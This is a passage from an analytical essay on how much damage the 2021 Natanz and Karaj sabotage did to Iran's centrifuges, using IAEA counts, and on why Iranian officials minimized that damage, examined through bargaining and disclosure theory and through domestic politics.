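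Counting cascades somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the newer centrifuges have more enrichment capacity. Heinonen estimated that one IR-2m had the capacity of four IR-1s. If an IR-4 has about the same capacity as an IR-2m, the cascades running on 24 May had around 70 percent of the capacity of those running on 3 April.

Output fell further than that, though the size of the drop is unclear from the published figures because the IAEA gave a single total for 16 February to 21 May, and 54 of those 94 days came before the attack. Iran estimated that the plant made 335.7 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5 percent in that period. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the production rate fell by at least half after the explosion.

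Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by 273 kilograms in that period, compared with 525 kilograms between the IAEA's November and February reports. At the earlier pace, the 54 days before the attack would have added nearly all of the 273 kilograms, leaving almost nothing for the 40 days after it. This estimate is rough because the stock includes material from the pilot plant, which Iran was running differently by then. Still, it suggests that the underground plant was mostly idle for some weeks, and that the 20 cascades running on 24 May were already a partial recovery.

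By 25 August, four and a half months after the explosion, Iran had 36 cascades running, one more than before the attack. The intelligence officials had estimated that it would take at least nine months to restore production, however, not cascades. The plant made 746.9 kilograms of enriched uranium between 22 May and 27 August, more than twice as much as in the previous period. But during June and July Iran sometimes fed it uranium already enriched to as much as 2 percent, 2,090 kilograms in all, and the IAEA noted that output was higher when it did. The total therefore doesn't show how much the plant would have made from natural uranium alone. The nine-month estimate looks too long, but these figures don't disprove it.

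The attack affected breakout time less than it affected the centrifuges, because Iran had a large stock of partly enriched uranium. In June the Institute for Science and International Security estimated the shortest breakout time at 2.3 months, and calculated that it would have been 1.75 months without the explosion. The Institute describes the difference as a month, although its figures differ by only a little over half a month. It warned that the true time after the attack might be longer.

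### How many centrifuges broke

None of this gives the number of broken machines. The Institute for Science and International Security inferred from the May count that half of the IR-1 and half of the IR-2m cascades "appear to have been destroyed". That would be three of the six installed IR-2m cascades, but only four had been running on 3 April, and the other two may never have started. A cascade without gas isn't necessarily broken. Some may have lacked power or needed their pipes cleaned or their rotors checked. Iran probably also left intact cascades idle after Stuxnet.

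The estimate of 2,700 broken centrifuges could also be too low. Six weeks is long enough to replace many centrifuges, so some of the cascades running on 24 May may have been full of new machines. The true number could be well below 2,700 or above it.

The number of replacement centrifuges would be the best evidence of the damage, and inspectors had counted replacements until shortly before the attack. In the last quarter with full monitoring, Iran took 97 IR-1s out of storage to replace failed ones at the plant, according to the IAEA. Iran brought 14 IR-1 cascades back into use between late May and late August. If every machine in them had broken, Iran would have needed about 2,400 replacements, about 25 times the usual number for a quarter. Cameras recorded the storage area, but Iran was withholding the footage. Iran may have emptied much of the storage area that summer, or most of the machines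 in the idle cascades may have survived.

The IAEA disclosed in September that Iran, citing safety and security, had kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a limited time after 11 April. This may be why the April update listed cascades of "up to" 5,060 IR-1s, when the figure for 3 April had been simply 5,060. The safety reason was plausible, since the hall contained damaged machines and possibly spilled uranium compounds, but the restriction also kept outsiders from seeing the damage when the most was visible.

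Zakani's "several thousand" remains possible, but only if nearly all the machines in the idle cascades had broken or many broken machines had been replaced before the May count. His claim that "most" of the infrastructure was gone fits the May figures less well, because 20 cascades were running, but it may have been true on the day he spoke. Salehi's claim that only IR-1s suffered is doubtful because fewer IR-2m cascades were running in May than in early April, although a single idle cascade is weak evidence of damage.

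Whether Salehi's other claim, that enrichment at Natanz had not stopped, was true depends on what he meant by Natanz. The site also contains the pilot plant, where inspectors found Iran almost ready to begin a new kind of enrichment on 14 April. The inspectors published no reading for the underground plant on 11 or 12 April. That plant had lost both its main and emergency power, so it can hardly have been enriching "vigorously", as he put it.

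### New machines and 60 percent enrichment

In his letter of 12 April, Zarif vowed to replace the centrifuges damaged in the attack with "even more advanced and sophisticated machines". The next day Abbas Araghchi, the deputy foreign minister leading Iran's team in Vienna, announced that Iran would add 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz and enrich uranium to 60 percent, according to The Iran Primer.

Iran had planned much of this expansion before the attack. In a notice dated 9 April, which the IAEA received on 12 April, Iran said it would install six more IR-1 cascades, containing 1,024 centrifuges. If these were Araghchi's 1,000 machines, he was presenting an existing plan as retaliation. The six IR-2m and two IR-4 cascades in place by 21 April had also appeared in earlier notices. One addition came after the explosion, when Iran wrote on 17 April that it would install four more IR-4 cascades.

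By 25 August Iran had not begun to install any of those four, or the six additional IR-1 cascades. All 30 IR-1 cascades were still in place and 29 were running, so Iran had recovered mainly by getting its oldest centrifuges running again. The Iran Times had suspected in May that the government might use the sabotage as an excuse to replace IR-1s with newer models, but the August count shows no sign of that at the underground plant.

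On 13 April, two days after the attack, Iran notified the IAEA of its move to 60 percent enrichment. Iran International reported that Araghchi claimed the same day that enrichment had already begun, but inspectors confirmed the start only on 17 April. Iran did the work in the pilot plant, so it did not need to repair the underground halls first. It fed uranium enriched to as much as 5 percent into two cascades, one of IR-4 centrifuges and one of the newer IR-6s.

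Iran declared that its first product was enriched to 55.3 percent, according to the IAEA. A sample that inspectors took on 22 April showed enrichment of up to 63 percent, which Iran attributed to fluctuations in the process. Iran changed how it arranged the cascades twice within a month. By 25 May it was enriching 5 percent material to 60 percent in a single cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges and feeding the leftover material to other cascades to make 20 and 5 percent uranium. A plant would normally enrich to 20 percent first and then enrich that material further. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that by skipping this step, Iran was learning lessons useful for making weapons-grade uranium.

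The IAEA estimated that Iran had only 2.4 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on 22 May, and 10 kilograms on 30 August. Ten kilograms at 60 percent contain 6 kilograms of uranium-235, a sixth of the amount in the 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that NTI uses in its example. So small a stock may or may not have restored any of the bargaining leverage that Iran lost in the explosion, but producing it showed that Iran could still do something new at Natanz within a week of losing power there.

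### The Karaj workshop, June to October 2021

Ten weeks after the blackout, saboteurs struck a workshop near Karaj, west of Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. State television said on 23 June that Iran had foiled the attack and that there were no casualties or damage, according to DW's *Iran says it foils 'sabotage attack' on nuclear building* (2021). The AEOI posted a Nour News report on its website that said the same.

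Satellite images soon cast doubt on this. Iran International's *Consultants Claim Satellite Shows Damage At Iran's Karaj Nuclear Site* reports that The Intel Lab, a consulting firm, published three of them on 3 July. The roof was intact on 21 June, had a small dark spot on 26 June, and by 1 July much of it seemed to be gone. The firm interpreted this as part of a clean-up.

Rabiei conceded some damage a few days later. He said that a hole had appeared in the roof of "one of the industrial sheds" and that workers had then taken the roof off to repair it. He called the damage to equipment "not remarkable", according to Ynetnews' *Iran accuses Israel of June attack on nuclear site*. His account of the roof fits the images well. Israel Hayom's *Iran blames Israel for 'terrorist' attack on Kharaj City centrifuge parts plant* attributes the loss of some 45 meters of roof to the attack, which fits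 less well because the spot in the images was still small three days afterward. The images can't confirm what he said about the equipment, which stood under the roof.

Iran removed the four IAEA cameras from the workshop after the attack and showed them to inspectors on 4 September. The IAEA reported that one was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and the agency asked Iran to find them. An explosion strong enough to destroy a camera may well have damaged the machines the camera was recording, but the agency published no inventory of those machines.

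AFP's *Iran urges UN to condemn Karaj nuclear site 'sabotage'* (2021) reported that on 3 October Mohammad Eslami, who had succeeded Salehi as head of the AEOI, said the attack had "severely damaged" the site. In June, officials had called the attack a failure. Eslami's account is probably closer to the truth, but Iran now had a reason to exaggerate the damage, because he was answering an IAEA complaint from a week earlier that Iran was refusing it access to the workshop. He said the cameras had suffered the worst damage, though two of them had looked intact to inspectors a month before.

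## How hidden damage could protect a bargaining position

A government that can do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms. In 2010 and 2021, Iran's ability to do well without an agreement depended partly on its centrifuges, so officials who played down the damage at Natanz may have been trying to protect Iran's position in the talks. Bargaining theory explains why a damaged state would want to hide its losses, but also why the other side would ignore whatever that state said about them.

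### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

The best-known version of the theory is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon, a political scientist, argued that because war is costly, two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome in advance. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

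They might still fight if each knew something about its own strength that the other did not. If both were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They could discover that one of them was wrong by sharing what they knew, but Fearon explains that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its weakness. Each knows this about the other, so neither can trust what it hears, and they may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

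Even a true warning can fail for this reason. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders expected to hear threats whether or not Russia intended to fight. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

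Fearon's other main example, which is closer to the case of Natanz, concerns military capability. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well their army could fight. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, and Russia might have offered one if it had known its real chances of winning. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its army was good, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, winning would have been harder.

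Fearon's argument applies even if failed nuclear talks don't lead to war. It requires only that failure harms both sides and that one side knows better than the other what it would have left afterward. For Iran, failure meant continued sanctions, perhaps more sabotage, and freedom to go on enriching uranium.

### A worked example

Suppose Iran is bargaining with a single opponent over a prize worth 1. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If the talks fail, Iran expects to end up with 0.5 of the prize if its plant is undamaged and 0.3 if it is damaged, and the opponent gets the rest. Each side also loses 0.1 if the talks fail, so Iran will accept no less than 0.4 if its plant is undamaged and no less than 0.2 if it is damaged. Iran knows whether its plant is damaged, but the opponent doesn't, and the opponent makes one final offer.

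Only offers of 0.2 and 0.4 make sense. Iran would accept 0.4 whether or not it is damaged, so the opponent has no reason to offer more. Only a damaged Iran would accept 0.2, and any offer in between gives a damaged Iran more than it needs while an undamaged Iran still refuses.

| | Iran undamaged | Iran damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Least that Iran accepts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Opponent's gain from offering 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
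| Opponent's gain from offering 0.2 | 0.4 (Iran refuses) | 0.8 |

Let q be the probability, in the opponent's mind, that the plant is damaged. Offering 0.4 gives the opponent 0.6 for certain. Offering 0.2 gives it 0.8 with probability q and 0.4 with probability 1 − q. The two offers are equally good when

0.6 = 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.5. The opponent therefore offers 0.4 while it thinks damage less than 50 percent likely, and 0.2 above that.

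A damaged Iran gets twice as much if the opponent's estimate of the likelihood of damage stays below the threshold, so it has a strong reason to keep its losses secret. But secrecy can hurt an undamaged Iran. Suppose the opponent thinks damage is 60 percent likely and offers 0.2. If the plant is intact, Iran refuses, the talks fail, and each side gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would have received from an even split. This is an example of Fearon's problem, because the two sides missed a deal they both would have preferred when the opponent didn't know whether the plant was damaged.

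An undamaged Iran cannot solve this by saying that its plant is fine, because a damaged Iran would say the same thing. If the opponent believed the claim, it would offer 0.4, and a damaged Iran would gain 0.2 by lying. The opponent therefore expects to hear the claim in either case and does not change its estimate. It still offers 0.4 if it already thought damage was 30 percent likely, and 0.2 if it thought damage was 60 percent likely.

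Fearon proved a more general version of this result. If a government gives up nothing by making an announcement, and the other side doesn't choose its demand at random, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears. The proof deals with private information about the cost of fighting, but the same reasoning applies to damage in the example above. He noted one exception that could matter for Iran. Governments that deal with each other often enough, in similar circumstances, may develop reputations for honesty that give their statements some credibility.

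This makes it harder to explain Iran's denials as a bargaining tactic, because a denial that everyone expects can't improve the offer. But Iran may still have had to deny damage to keep the offer from getting worse. If a state always denies damage, an official who refuses to do so invites the suspicion that something is badly wrong.

An inspection report can change the opponent's offer because Iran doesn't control the report's contents. Suppose inspectors would find many idle cascades 80 percent of the time if the plant were damaged and 20 percent of the time if it were intact, since cascades also stand idle for ordinary reasons. An opponent that initially put the chance of damage at 30 percent would raise its estimate to about 63 percent after such a finding and cut its offer from 0.4 to 0.2. If the opponent started at 60 percent and inspectors found the cascades running, its estimate would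 fall to about 27 percent, and it would raise its offer to 0.4 and save the deal.

A state that wants good terms after its facilities are damaged should worry more about what inspectors see, and when they publish it, than about its own press statements. If hiding the damage helped Iran in 2021, the restrictions on inspectors and the seven-week wait for a full count probably helped more than its spokesmen's statements did.

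The 50 percent threshold depends on how much the damage matters. It equals the two sides' combined loss from failure, 0.2, divided by the sum of that loss and the gap between the two offers, also 0.2. If damage lowered Iran's expected share only from 0.5 to 0.45, the gap would shrink to 0.05 and the threshold would rise to 80 percent. The opponent would then need to be at least that confident of damage before it risked a tougher offer, and a damaged Iran would gain only 0.05 by hiding the damage. Minimizing is most useful when the damage is large enough to change the terms and outsiders are unsure about it.

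### When silence reveals damage

Iran could also have offered proof by letting inspectors walk through the halls the next morning or handing over the recordings from its centrifuge stores. In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each showed that when one side has evidence it can show or withhold but can't fake, it ends up revealing everything, because the other side assumes the worst about anyone who conceals. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) call this result "unraveling" in *From Design to Disclosure*.

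Suppose that 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of a state's plant may be working, that all five levels are equally likely, and that the state can prove the true level without any drawback. If every state kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 50 percent. A state with 100 or 75 percent of its plant working would therefore do better by proving it. Only states at 50, 25 and 0 percent would then stay silent, so outsiders would take silence to mean 25 percent on average. That would give the state at 50 percent a reason to prove its level, and then the state at 25. Only a state with nothing working would have no reason to offer proof, so outsiders could infer the damage from its silence.

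At Natanz, this would mean that any refusal to show the halls amounted to admitting damage. But the result depends on several conditions, and Iran's situation met few of them.

Silence can reveal damage only if proof of strength would bring the stronger state a better deal. In the numerical example, it would not. An undamaged Iran that proves its plant is intact receives the lowest offer it will accept, 0.4. If it proves nothing and the opponent offers 0.2, it refuses and still ends up with 0.4 after the losses from failure. It therefore has no reason to bother with proof, so its silence reveals nothing, and a damaged Iran can stay silent too. Ali and colleagues studied this problem in general, using the example of a buyer who can show a seller how much she values a product before the seller names a final price. If she reveals her true value, the seller charges exactly that and leaves her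 with no gain. They prove that voluntary disclosure in settings like this can lead to outcomes ranging from complete openness to complete silence.

One of their applications is closer to arms control. A proposer suggests a policy to someone who can veto it and keep the status quo. If the person with the veto reveals exactly what she wants, the proposer offers just enough to get her to agree, so she too gains nothing from full disclosure.

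Real talks rarely come down to one final offer, and the delegations in Vienna met for round after round. If Iran and its opponent split the gains from agreement evenly, an undamaged Iran that proved its condition would get 0.5 in the example, and a damaged one 0.3. Proof would then be worth at least 0.1 to an undamaged Iran if its opponent would otherwise assume damage. This partly restores the unraveling argument, so how much outsiders can conclude from Iran's silence depends on the form of the bargaining.

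Proof must also do little harm to the side that offers it. In the even-split version, an undamaged Iran would keep quiet if the harm from proving its condition exceeded the 0.1 it stood to gain. Opening the halls would have been risky for Iran because it could have helped a saboteur plan the next attack.

Outsiders can infer damage from silence only if they are sure that the state has evidence to show. After a blackout, technicians can't tell which rotors have survived until they open the casings, and in 2009 Iran may not have known what was breaking its machines. Suppose that damage is 30 percent likely, and that half the time an undamaged Iran has no proof to offer yet. If an undamaged Iran shows proof whenever it can, it is silent in 35 percent of all cases, and a damaged Iran is silent in another 30 percent. The chance of damage given silence is then 46 percent, just below the threshold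 in the example, so the opponent still offers 0.4. A damaged Iran can therefore stay silent without getting a worse offer for as long as its engineers could plausibly still be checking the machines.

The other side must also be suspicious enough to infer something from silence. Ali and colleagues note that disclosure can break down when listeners are naive. Diplomats who had negotiated with Iran for years were unlikely to be naive, though some newspaper readers may have been.

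Finally, Iran was already withholding camera recordings before the explosion, so other governments couldn't treat the missing footage in April as a sign of damage. Iran also kept inspectors out of the space between the cascades, which was more suspicious, but the IAEA didn't disclose this until September.

Milgrom's later paper *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines what laws and regulations can add when sellers choose which evidence to show buyers. Nuclear safeguards partly address the same problem. They require a state to admit inspectors whether its plants are running well or badly, so other governments don't have to guess why it keeps inspectors out. Iran regained some choice over what to show when it reduced inspectors' access in February 2021.

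### Geneva, December 2010

Ahmadinejad admitted on 29 November 2010, about a week before the Geneva meeting, that software had caused problems with centrifuges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Ahmadinejad admits centrifuges damaged by virus*, he announced at the same news conference that Iran had accepted a date for the talks. The timing of his admission is strange if Iran was minimizing the damage to protect its bargaining position. Nobody had forced him to mention the centrifuges, and Zetter called the admission a surprise.

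Ahmadinejad's admission that "a limited number" of centrifuges had been affected could fit a bargaining strategy. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, contrasted the November halt in enrichment with officials' claims that the work was continuing "without pause". A flat denial was becoming less useful, while the admission revealed little about the damage, and Ahmadinejad added that the trouble was over. He also made clear that he did not consider it a reason for concessions. Solar Daily, a trade news site, reported him as saying that Iran's right to enrich uranium was "non-negotiable".

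Blaming malware might even have strengthened Iran's bargaining position. Foreign governments could see from inspection reports that many centrifuges at Natanz were not working. They would expect the failures to continue if they blamed poor engineering, but would expect the plant to recover if they blamed sabotage that Iran had discovered and stopped. In the numerical example, Iran's position depends on the share it expects if the talks fail, which depends on how well the plant will run in the future. But there is no direct evidence that Ahmadinejad reasoned this way, and he made the announcement on a day when attackers had killed one Iranian nuclear scientist and wounded another, which gave him other reasons to talk about foreign enemies.

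There is little sign that the damage affected the six powers' demands. Crail reported after the Geneva meeting that the six still insisted that Iran suspend enrichment, as the Security Council required, and cooperate with the IAEA's investigations. In *Nuclear Enrichment Impasse Looms Again*, published by the Carnegie Endowment five days after the admission, Chubin (2010) expected the talks to face "the same huge obstacles as past diplomacy". The six wanted Iran to stop all its centrifuges, and Iran refused to discuss stopping any, which may explain why the number of working machines had no obvious effect on the terms. It could have affected how urgently each side wanted a deal, but their public positions do not show this.

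By contrast, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) argue in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* that Stuxnet made Iran more willing to negotiate by misleading it about its own abilities. In their formal model, a state can't directly observe its program's chance of success. It sees only a signal, such as how often its machines break, and secret sabotage makes that signal look worse. If the state values success at 1 and the harm from sanctions at 0.3, it should give up when it thinks its chance of success is below 30 percent.

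Suppose the true chance of success is 50 percent and sabotage makes it look like 25. A state that thinks sabotage is 10 percent likely estimates its chance at 27.5 percent and gives up. If it thinks sabotage is 50 percent likely, it estimates 37.5 percent and continues. The deception therefore fails once the victim thinks sabotage is likely enough. In Fearon's account, Iran knows more about its plant than its opponents do, but in this model the attacker knows something about the plant that Iran does not. Both may have been true during 2009, with Iran knowing how many machines had failed and the attackers knowing why.

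Their historical evidence is weaker than their model. They point to secret contacts between Iran and the United States that were maturing by late 2010, and to the 2015 agreement, but concede that nobody can know what would have happened without Stuxnet. Sanctions were also putting pressure on Iran in those years, and Natanz's growing output gave its leaders some reason for confidence. If the argument is right, though, Iran's failures stopped looking like its own fault after Ahmadinejad's admission, and openness about the cause would have helped Iran at home as well as abroad.

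### Vienna, April 2021

In 2021 the damage came during talks about the program itself, so the bargaining motive is more plausible. Iranian officials publicly linked the damage to the talks. Vićić and colleagues quote Foreign Minister Zarif telling lawmakers that if the attackers thought they had weakened Iran's bargaining position, "this cowardly act will strengthen our position in the talks". He argued that Iran could now fill Natanz with advanced centrifuges with several times the capacity of the old ones.

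Zarif didn't need to deny the damage to make this argument. He conceded in his letter to the UN Secretary-General that centrifuges were broken, and claimed only that the loss would not matter in Vienna. That claim was about the machines Iran would have later, which no inspector could check in April. By Fearon's reasoning, it still wasn't credible evidence of Iran's strength, since Zarif would have said the same thing whether Iran had 2,000 spare centrifuges in storage or 200.

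The letter also suggests that he was less confident than he sounded. In the text reproduced by The Iran Primer, he warns the United States to stop considering economic pressure or "the recent nuclear terrorism" as "negotiating leverage". If Iran's government had been sure that the sabotage gave its opponents no leverage, it would have had little reason to warn them against using it. He may have had other reasons for the warning, since he also used it to tell Washington that Iran would hold the United States partly responsible for Israel's actions.

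Some outside observers thought the explosion had reduced Iran's leverage. In *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*, an analysis for the defense publisher Janes, Punja wrote that replacing the IR-1s with advanced centrifuges "would rebuild the leverage Tehran has" in the talks, which implies that Iran had lost some. But Punja was interpreting Iran's announcements and had no access to the negotiations.

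Iran also took action by raising its enrichment level to 60 percent. Fearon argued that actions can inform an opponent where words can't, provided that they have drawbacks serious enough to deter a weaker state. His examples were building weapons, moving troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Iran's move had such drawbacks because it further breached the agreement Iran was trying to revive and risked angering the European governments that wanted the talks to succeed.

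Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment was a poor signal of the underground plant's condition. Iran needed only a few cascades in a separate building, so it could have reached that level whether half of its IR-1 centrifuges were broken or none were. If other governments learned anything from the move, it was about Iran's willingness to escalate.

The new enrichment level could still have helped Iran by changing what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose the new level added 0.1 to Iran's expected share in the numerical example, whether or not Iran was damaged. The least Iran would accept would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 if undamaged and from 0.2 to 0.3 if damaged. The threshold would stay at 50 percent, but both possible offers would be 0.1 higher, so Iran would gain regardless of what the other side believed about the damage. This is a better way to recover leverage than a denial, and it may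 explain why Iran was willing to admit damage on 12 April and announce the new enrichment level the next day.

Araghchi's promise of 1,000 more centrifuges, which probably repeated an existing plan, was weaker. A public promise can commit a government to act if breaking it would be embarrassing, but Iran seems to have faced no visible consequences for its delay in installing them.

There is little evidence that the explosion changed anyone's demands. Vićić and colleagues write that the 2021 attacks had "seemingly no impact" on the negotiations, and that the talks eventually stalled partly because Iran was unwilling to make early concessions. They rely mostly on Zarif's public statement and on how the talks ended years later. Comparing the governments' offers on 9 April and 15 April would be much better evidence, but the negotiations were private.

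Unchanged demands would also be hard to interpret. Iran may have hidden its losses well enough, or the 60 percent enrichment may have made up for them. Or other governments may have thought the plant was badly damaged but not been confident enough to risk a tougher offer. In the numerical example, an opponent whose estimate rises from 10 to 45 percent still makes the same offer.

The terms under discussion also made the damage less important. A restored JCPOA would have allowed Iran its 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz regardless of how many of them worked, so Iran had lost mainly machines that it would have kept under the agreement. It still had its large stock of enriched uranium and most of its advanced centrifuges to trade, which it would have had to give up or limit. If the explosion also lengthened Iran's breakout time by only about half a month, the loss of leverage was closer to the example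 where hiding damage gains 0.05 than to the one where it gains 0.2.

The later failure of the talks doesn't show that hidden damage prevented a deal. *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke's 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that private information and reasons to misrepresent it are necessary for conflict between rational states but not sufficient. In the numerical example, talks always succeed if the opponent thinks damage is less than 50 percent likely, even though Iran is keeping a secret.

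Fearon pointed to a gap in the evidence for his own theory. If private information about military strength mattered greatly in crises, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from an opponent's refusal to back down that it was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders often revised their views of how determined an opponent was. By the same reasoning, other governments may have learned something about Iran's resolve from its toughness after April 2021, but very little about its centrifuges.

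The June 2025 strikes are a rough check on whether destroying centrifuges weakens Iran's stated demands. Israel and the United States openly did far more physical damage than any earlier saboteur. Writing that December, Vićić and colleagues found little sign that Iran had become more willing to bargain. They quote Araghchi, by then foreign minister, as rejecting American terms and saying that Iran could not stop enriching. His words are no more reliable than Zarif's were in 2021, but they suggest that Iranian leaders take a hard public line after an attack whether or not they can hide the damage.

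### What the suspected attackers already knew

Iran could not easily have hidden the damage from whoever caused it. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have created Stuxnet, and American diplomats took part in the Geneva talks. After the 2021 sabotage at Natanz, suspicion fell on Israel, which took no part in the Vienna talks, and the White House said that the United States was "not involved in any manner". Even so, American intelligence officials were among the sources of the nine-month recovery estimate. The United States, whose sanctions Iran most wanted lifted, already had reason to think that the damage was serious, and Iran's public statements were unlikely to change that view.

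The other governments in the talks, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, knew less. They had to rely on inspectors, satellite images, their own intelligence services and whatever the Americans or Israelis chose to tell them. They had reason to discount some of what the Americans and Israelis said, as well as Iran's denials, because a suspected attacker has an interest in making its operation look effective. Iran may therefore have hoped to keep at least some of these governments unsure about the damage.

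How much Iran could have gained from this depends on who controlled the concessions. In Vienna the main concession at stake was relief from American sanctions, so the doubts of European diplomats mattered only indirectly. Such doubts could have mattered more in 2010, when the six powers were trying to hold a common position based on Security Council resolutions and Russia and China could veto any new ones. If Moscow or Beijing believed that Natanz was barely affected, or that it was crippled, that might have changed their view of how much pressure Iran needed. The public record of the Geneva talks contains no sign that this happened.

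Recovery time is a better answer to the objection, because even an attacker who knew the exact damage couldn't be sure of it. Israel and the United States could not have worked out from the number of centrifuges broken on 11 April how many spares Iran had, how many rotor tubes it had made since February, or how fast its technicians could clean the pipes. Public estimates in April ranged from a quick repair to nine months or more.

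Uncertainty about recovery can protect a state's bargaining position even when everyone agrees about the damage. The numerical example depends on how much the plant could do after the talks failed. An opponent might be certain that the plant was damaged in April but think there was only a 40 percent chance that it would stay damaged long enough to matter. The opponent would then behave as though q were 0.4 and offer the higher amount.

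In bargaining, "we will soon recover" is a more useful claim than "nothing broke" because outsiders have less evidence against it. Iranian officials moved toward it each time, as when Ahmadinejad said the problems were over and Zarif promised better machines. Any government might reassure people this way after an attack, so the pattern is weak evidence of a bargaining motive, though it fits that motive better than the flat denials do. The 2021 reassurance also proved partly true, since the plant had recovered by late August.

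## Credibility at home and pressure to retaliate

Iranian officials described the damage at Natanz to their own public as well as to foreign diplomats. At home, admitting damage could show that the authorities had failed to protect a program they presented as a national achievement, and it could lead to demands for revenge that Iran's leaders did not want to meet. Both risks gave officials a reason to make the damage sound small. Blaming a powerful foreign enemy can reduce the embarrassment by taking attention away from Iran's own engineers, but it increases the demands for revenge.

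### The day after the celebration

On 10 April 2021, the day before the blackout, Rouhani and Salehi attended an exhibition for National Nuclear Technology Day (EA WorldView, 2021). Salehi said in a television interview that Iran had not expected to start its new IR-6 cascade for another seven or eight years. He also claimed that Iran had more enrichment capacity than before the JCPOA, according to *Iranian Nuclear Chief Ali-Akbar Salehi One Day Before Natanz Nuclear Facility Blast* (2021), a translation by MEMRI, a Washington group that monitors Middle Eastern media. If he had admitted a day later that thousands of centrifuges were broken, Iranians would have had good reason to doubt the boast and could have asked how saboteurs had reached the same site twice in ten months.

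It was unclear who should answer for the sabotage at Natanz. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran ran the plant, but the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, were in charge of its security, according to the Iran Times. Rouhani's first vice president, Es'haq Jahangiri, complained that "nobody is ready to be responsible" and asked which body was supposed to stop the country's enemies. He didn't name the Guards, but the newspaper interpreted his remarks as referring to them.

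The government therefore had less reason to hide the attack than to hide the damage. Calling the blackout terrorism drew attention to Israel and to the security services that had failed to stop it. Broken centrifuges made the AEOI look worse, because its emergency power supply had not protected them. This may be why Salehi spoke of terrorism within hours while his organization denied any damage. But a government that wanted to embarrass the Guards could have done it better by admitting a large loss, whereas Rouhani's officials kept saying the loss was small.

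### Rouhani's officials and their critics

Salehi, Kamalvandi, Rabiei, Khatibzadeh and Zarif all spoke for Rouhani's government and played down the loss. Araghchi gave the lowest figure. He said Iran would replace "the 60 centrifuges, which may have been damaged", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*. That is fewer than Iran had replaced in an ordinary quarter before the attack, and so low that it may be a slip or a mistranslation.

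Rouhani claimed on 14 April that Iran had already replaced the damaged IR-1s with IR-6s (National Iranian American Council, *Rouhani Voices Support for Talks with the US*, 2021). Inspectors found no IR-6 cascades running in the underground plant in May or August.

Zakani, the hardline head of parliament's research center, gave a much higher number, but he was complaining about security rather than reporting a damage survey. According to The Jewish Press (2021), he asked whether it was normal that Israelis could reach the plant's electricity system and destroy several thousand centrifuges "in one instant". The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group that favors diplomacy, adds that he called other officials' assurances of a quick repair "incorrect promises" and demanded more accountability. A large number strengthened his complaint, but "several thousand" is much closer than 60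 to the roughly 2,700 centrifuges that stood idle six weeks later.

Zakani's claim about explosives hidden in equipment the AEOI had sent abroad for repair also gained some support later. In January 2025 Zarif said the AEOI had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israelis had installed explosives, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. He described a purchase rather than a repair and didn't elaborate, but he conceded Zakani's main point that saboteurs had hidden explosives in the AEOI's equipment.

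Fereydoun Abbasi, the former AEOI head, did not say how many machines broke, but he compared the blackout with an earlier attack on Fordow, Iran's other enrichment plant. Iran International reported him as saying that in 2013 saboteurs had blown up power lines 30 kilometers from Fordow and batteries inside it, but that precautions had saved the centrifuges. The National Iranian American Council dates the attack to 2012. Abbasi ran the AEOI from 2011 to 2013, so either date falls within his tenure, and he was contrasting his own success with Salehi's failure.

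Abbasi also called the blackout the fifth attack on Natanz, which the Iran Times took to mean that the Guards had covered up earlier ones. The only other attack he identified was a bomb at an electricity tower in 2011, which had failed to cut the plant's power and so also made his own time in charge look good.

The presidential election in June gave Rouhani and his critics more reason to argue about the damage. Rouhani could not run again, but a deal that lifted sanctions might have helped a candidate who supported the JCPOA. According to Iran International's *Rouhani Calls 60% Enrichment 'Answer To Evil-Doing'*, he accused critics of opposing the Vienna talks because they feared this outcome. Rouhani had reason to play down the damage, since heavy damage would have strengthened calls to abandon the talks. On the day of the attack, the managing director of Javan, a newspaper affiliated with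 the Guards, tweeted that he would halt the talks. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who said Iran suffered from "security pollution", ran for president in the election, as did Zakani.

On 16 April Mashregh News, a website affiliated with the Guards, attacked the government for minimizing the damage. MEMRI's *Mutual Accusations In Iran* (2021) translates the editorial, which summed up Salehi and Zarif's message as "no big deal that it exploded, we'll build a better" one. The AEOI replied on 6 May that the enemy had not struck a significant blow and that Mashregh had helped Iran's enemies by "highlighting the incident". It also accused the media of "inflating the limited damage" to an industry that was a source of "honor and pride".

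In its editorial, Mashregh also minimized the earlier damage, claiming that sabotage and cyberattacks had been "completely ineffective" from 2009 to 2013, a period that includes Stuxnet. Ahmadinejad was president for nearly all of that time, and Mashregh used those years to argue that Salehi had managed the AEOI badly since.

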